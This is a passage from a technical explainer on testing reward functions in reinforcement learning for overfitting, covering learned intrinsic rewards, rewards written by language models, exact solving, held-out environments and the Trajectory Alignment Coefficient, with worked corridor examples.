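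This test is easier to fail than the formal definition implies, because a reward fails if it does worse with just one algorithm. When Booth and colleagues instead averaged over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 experts (46%) had overfit their rewards. Neither test used the expert's own algorithm and settings, so some submitted rewards may have done worse under those conditions too. Those rewards would be poor choices, but not overfit.

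These percentages describe people who tried about four rewards each, so they don't carry over to an automated outer loop. Such a loop doesn't judge situations one at a time, but it can try thousands of rewards, which gives it more chances to find one that suits a particular learner. The experiment with 5,196 rewards is more relevant because it trained an agent on every candidate and ranked the results, as an exhaustive outer loop would. Booth and colleagues also point out that automated methods usually optimize the reward first and then tune the learner around it. They suggest that optimizing both together may be better.

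### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Training the reward on many tasks and many new learners can guard against overfitting. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, the outer loop draws a new task and a new random policy for each lifetime. A neural network with memory computes an intrinsic reward from everything that has happened in that lifetime, and the policy learns only from this reward. The outer loop adjusts the network to increase the true return over the whole lifetime. Only the network carries over to the next lifetime, so the reward cannot depend on one policy's starting point.

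One test of transfer used a 5 × 5 room with three objects, A, B and C. An episode ends when the agent reaches an object, and a lifetime lasts 50 episodes. The true rewards stay fixed within a lifetime but change between lifetimes. A gives between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. A good agent tries A and C once each and then keeps returning to the better one. Agents trained on the learned reward behaved almost this way.

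The researchers then gave the same reward to new agents that differed from those used in training. Some had their left and right moves swapped, and their up and down moves swapped too. Others had four extra diagonal moves, and others used Q-learning instead of the original policy-gradient method. The reward remained useful in all three cases, but policies carried over from earlier lifetimes did poorly with reversed moves because they had been learned with the original controls.

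The reward could transfer because the network rewards changes in the agent's state, whatever action caused them. LIRPG's intrinsic reward takes the action as an input, so if it had learned to reward "left", it would encourage the wrong movement once the controls were reversed.

When the controls and the algorithm stayed the same, one method that transferred a policy did better than the learned reward. A transferred policy can already move around, while a new agent must first learn how from the reward.

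The transfer tests all used this room, with object values drawn from the same ranges as in training. The learned rewards' behaviour suggests that they could fail under other conditions. In this room, the reward discourages visits to B, which was never better than C during training. If B became the best object, the reward would steer the agent away from it. In another version, A and C exchanged values every 250 episodes, and the learned reward began to penalize visits to the better object a few episodes before each exchange. This helped agents adapt, but in a room where the values never changed, the same penalty would drive them away from the best object for no benefit.

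These results are compatible with those of Booth and colleagues, who measured whether the ranking of many rewards stayed the same. A reward learned with one algorithm can still be useful for Q-learning without being among the best rewards for it.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models have written rewards for many robots and tasks, but this is evidence about the method of writing rewards, not about whether any one reward transfers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subtasks, cites Eureka's success with different robot bodies when discussing transfer. Eureka wrote a new reward program for each task, so its results do not show whether one program would work on several robots.

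Later studies also leave open whether a reward designed for one learner or environment works in another. To apply its method to MuJoCo's simulated robots, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adapted the prompt, changed PPO's settings and had the language model write new rewards. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports that the average candidate fails and that a designer needs several runs of the search to find a good one. A reward that passes one search is therefore an exception selected from the candidates, and it needs new tests before anyone relies on it.

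*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of producing rewards on seven tasks with four simulated robots, using PPO throughout. No method did well on every task. On one four-legged robot, two methods scored above 65% on measures of correct movement for all three gaits, but others' scores varied widely. For a trot, Eureka's rewards scored 79.6%, while those from LAPP, which learns from a language model's preferences, scored zero. For a canter, Eureka's rewards scored 0.8% and LAPP's 70.8%. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the two gaits used different simulators, training budgets and scoring rules, and each method produced a new reward for each gait.

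The researchers also ran a trot policy on a physical robot. This tests whether the policy works outside the simulator, but the robot did no further learning from the reward. A direct test of the reward would keep the reward program fixed and use it to train new agents with another algorithm, in another simulator or on another robot. Some programs would need translating first because they refer to particular joints or sensor readings.

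### Solving small environments exactly

If an environment is small enough and the designer knows its transition probabilities, the designer can compute the optimal policy for the training reward without trial and error, then measure that policy's true return. Booth and colleagues did this for all 12 arrangements of food and water. They used value iteration, which applies the Bellman optimality equation repeatedly until the values almost stop changing.

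This detects a wrong optimum even if no learner has found it yet. In the corridor, it would show immediately that a bonus of 0.5 on C1 makes going back and forth optimal, which took the agent in the earlier example about 260 episodes to reveal. It would also show that a bonus of 0.1 on the exit is harmless in the corridors of three and four moves but not in the corridor of five.

The solver has to use the learner's discount factor, and it should account for every optimal policy. If the cleaning robot's training reward ignores the kitchen, cleaning it and skipping it are equally good under that reward, and a solver that returns only one policy might return the one that cleans. The designer therefore needs the lowest true return among all policies optimal for the training reward.

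An exact solution doesn't measure learning speed, so the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] would pass at γ = 0.99 despite its poor score there. The method is also harder to apply to a reward that depends on the agent's whole lifetime, because the solver would have to treat every possible history as a separate state.

### Retraining and held-out environments

Training new agents with other algorithms, settings and random seeds can reveal whether the learned reward overfits to one learner. Changing only the seed shows whether the original score was lucky. The designer should also train each learner on the true reward. If a learner fails with both rewards, the problem may be the learner rather than the learned reward.

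The choice of learners determines which faults can appear. A learner that takes more random actions finds the loop at C1 sooner, so it can expose some late failures with less training. But if every learner is too weak to find a loop, or stops too soon, the reward will score well with all of them. A low score could come from either slow learning or a wrong optimum. If the reward compensates for a particular learner's limits, a low score with other learners matters only if the designer plans to use them.

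A designer can test whether a reward overfits the environment by setting some environments aside during the search and later training new agents in them. New agents are needed because running an already trained policy there would test the policy rather than the reward. In the expert study, a designer who had searched only with food and water in adjacent corners could have caught 11 more faulty rewards by holding out environments where these were in opposite corners.

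Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) report a successful transfer of this kind in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They learned a reward for fast driving in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 from comparisons of laps driven in 19 cars, then used it to train an agent to drive all 552 cars in the game. This agent's average lap took 270.7 seconds, compared with 276.0 for an agent trained on the default reward. The test was narrow because the track stayed the same and the researchers learned only one weight, on progress along the track.

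Held-out environments can reveal only the faults that occur in them. A reward that fails in one environment in ten has a 28% chance of passing every test in a random sample of 12 environments, and a 4% chance in a sample of 30. If the designer uses the results to revise the reward, those environments are no longer held out, and the next test needs new ones.

### Comparing how the reward and the designer rank trajectories

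Judging a reward by training agents is expensive, and repeated rounds of it can cause the overfitting that the designer wants to avoid. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that requires no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did, and chooses the better one in each pair. A computer then compares the same pairs by their returns under the training reward. The coefficient is a form of Kendall's tau:

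(P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the person and the reward, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose the designer ranks four trajectories in the corridor by true return: walking straight to the goal, reaching it after one detour back to S, leaving at once, and going back and forth between S and C1 forever.

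| Training reward | Straight to goal | Goal after detour | Exit | Back and forth | Coefficient | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | goal |
| 0.1 on the exit | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.67 | goal |
| 0.3 on the exit | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.33 | exit |
| 0.5 per entry into C1 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 0.60 | 2.63 | −0.33 | back and forth |

The coefficient detects a fault in all three altered rewards, including the small exit bonus. Detecting that fault is useful because the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged here but makes the wrong policy optimal in a longer corridor. The result depends on which trajectories the designer compares. If the designer compares only the straight route and the exit, the bonus on C1 gets a perfect 1 because the comparison omits the loop.

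A high coefficient doesn't guarantee the right optimum either. With ten trajectories and no ties, a reward that swaps only the best two agrees on 44 of 45 pairs and scores 0.96. A designer therefore needs to check which pairs the reward swaps, particularly near the top.

The 2025 paper proves that potential-based shaping never changes the coefficient if the trajectories are endless and share the same distribution of starting states. If the starting states differ, shaping can lower the coefficient even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, with a potential of 0.5 on C1, going from C1 to the goal has a true return of 0.90 but a training return of 0.40. Taking the exit from S has a return of 0.60 under both rewards, so the training reward reverses the order of the two trajectories. Short clips cut from longer episodes can cause the same problem, because their returns still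 include the potential of the last state.

In a study of 11 practitioners, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people design rewards. The participants adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad. They all saw 15 pairs of videos, an expert's preferences, and the returns that their current weights gave each trajectory. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Both averages are uncertain because the groups were so small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Agents trained on the task's default reward succeeded every time, so even the participants who saw the coefficient often ended up with a flawed reward.

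A designer who has a true reward can use it to rank thousands of trajectories automatically, though the coefficient does not require one. These trajectories should include some from agents trained on the reward being tested, since those agents are the most likely to find its loopholes. The coefficient depends only on the reward, the discount factor and the trajectories compared, so it still cannot show whether a particular learner will find a good policy.
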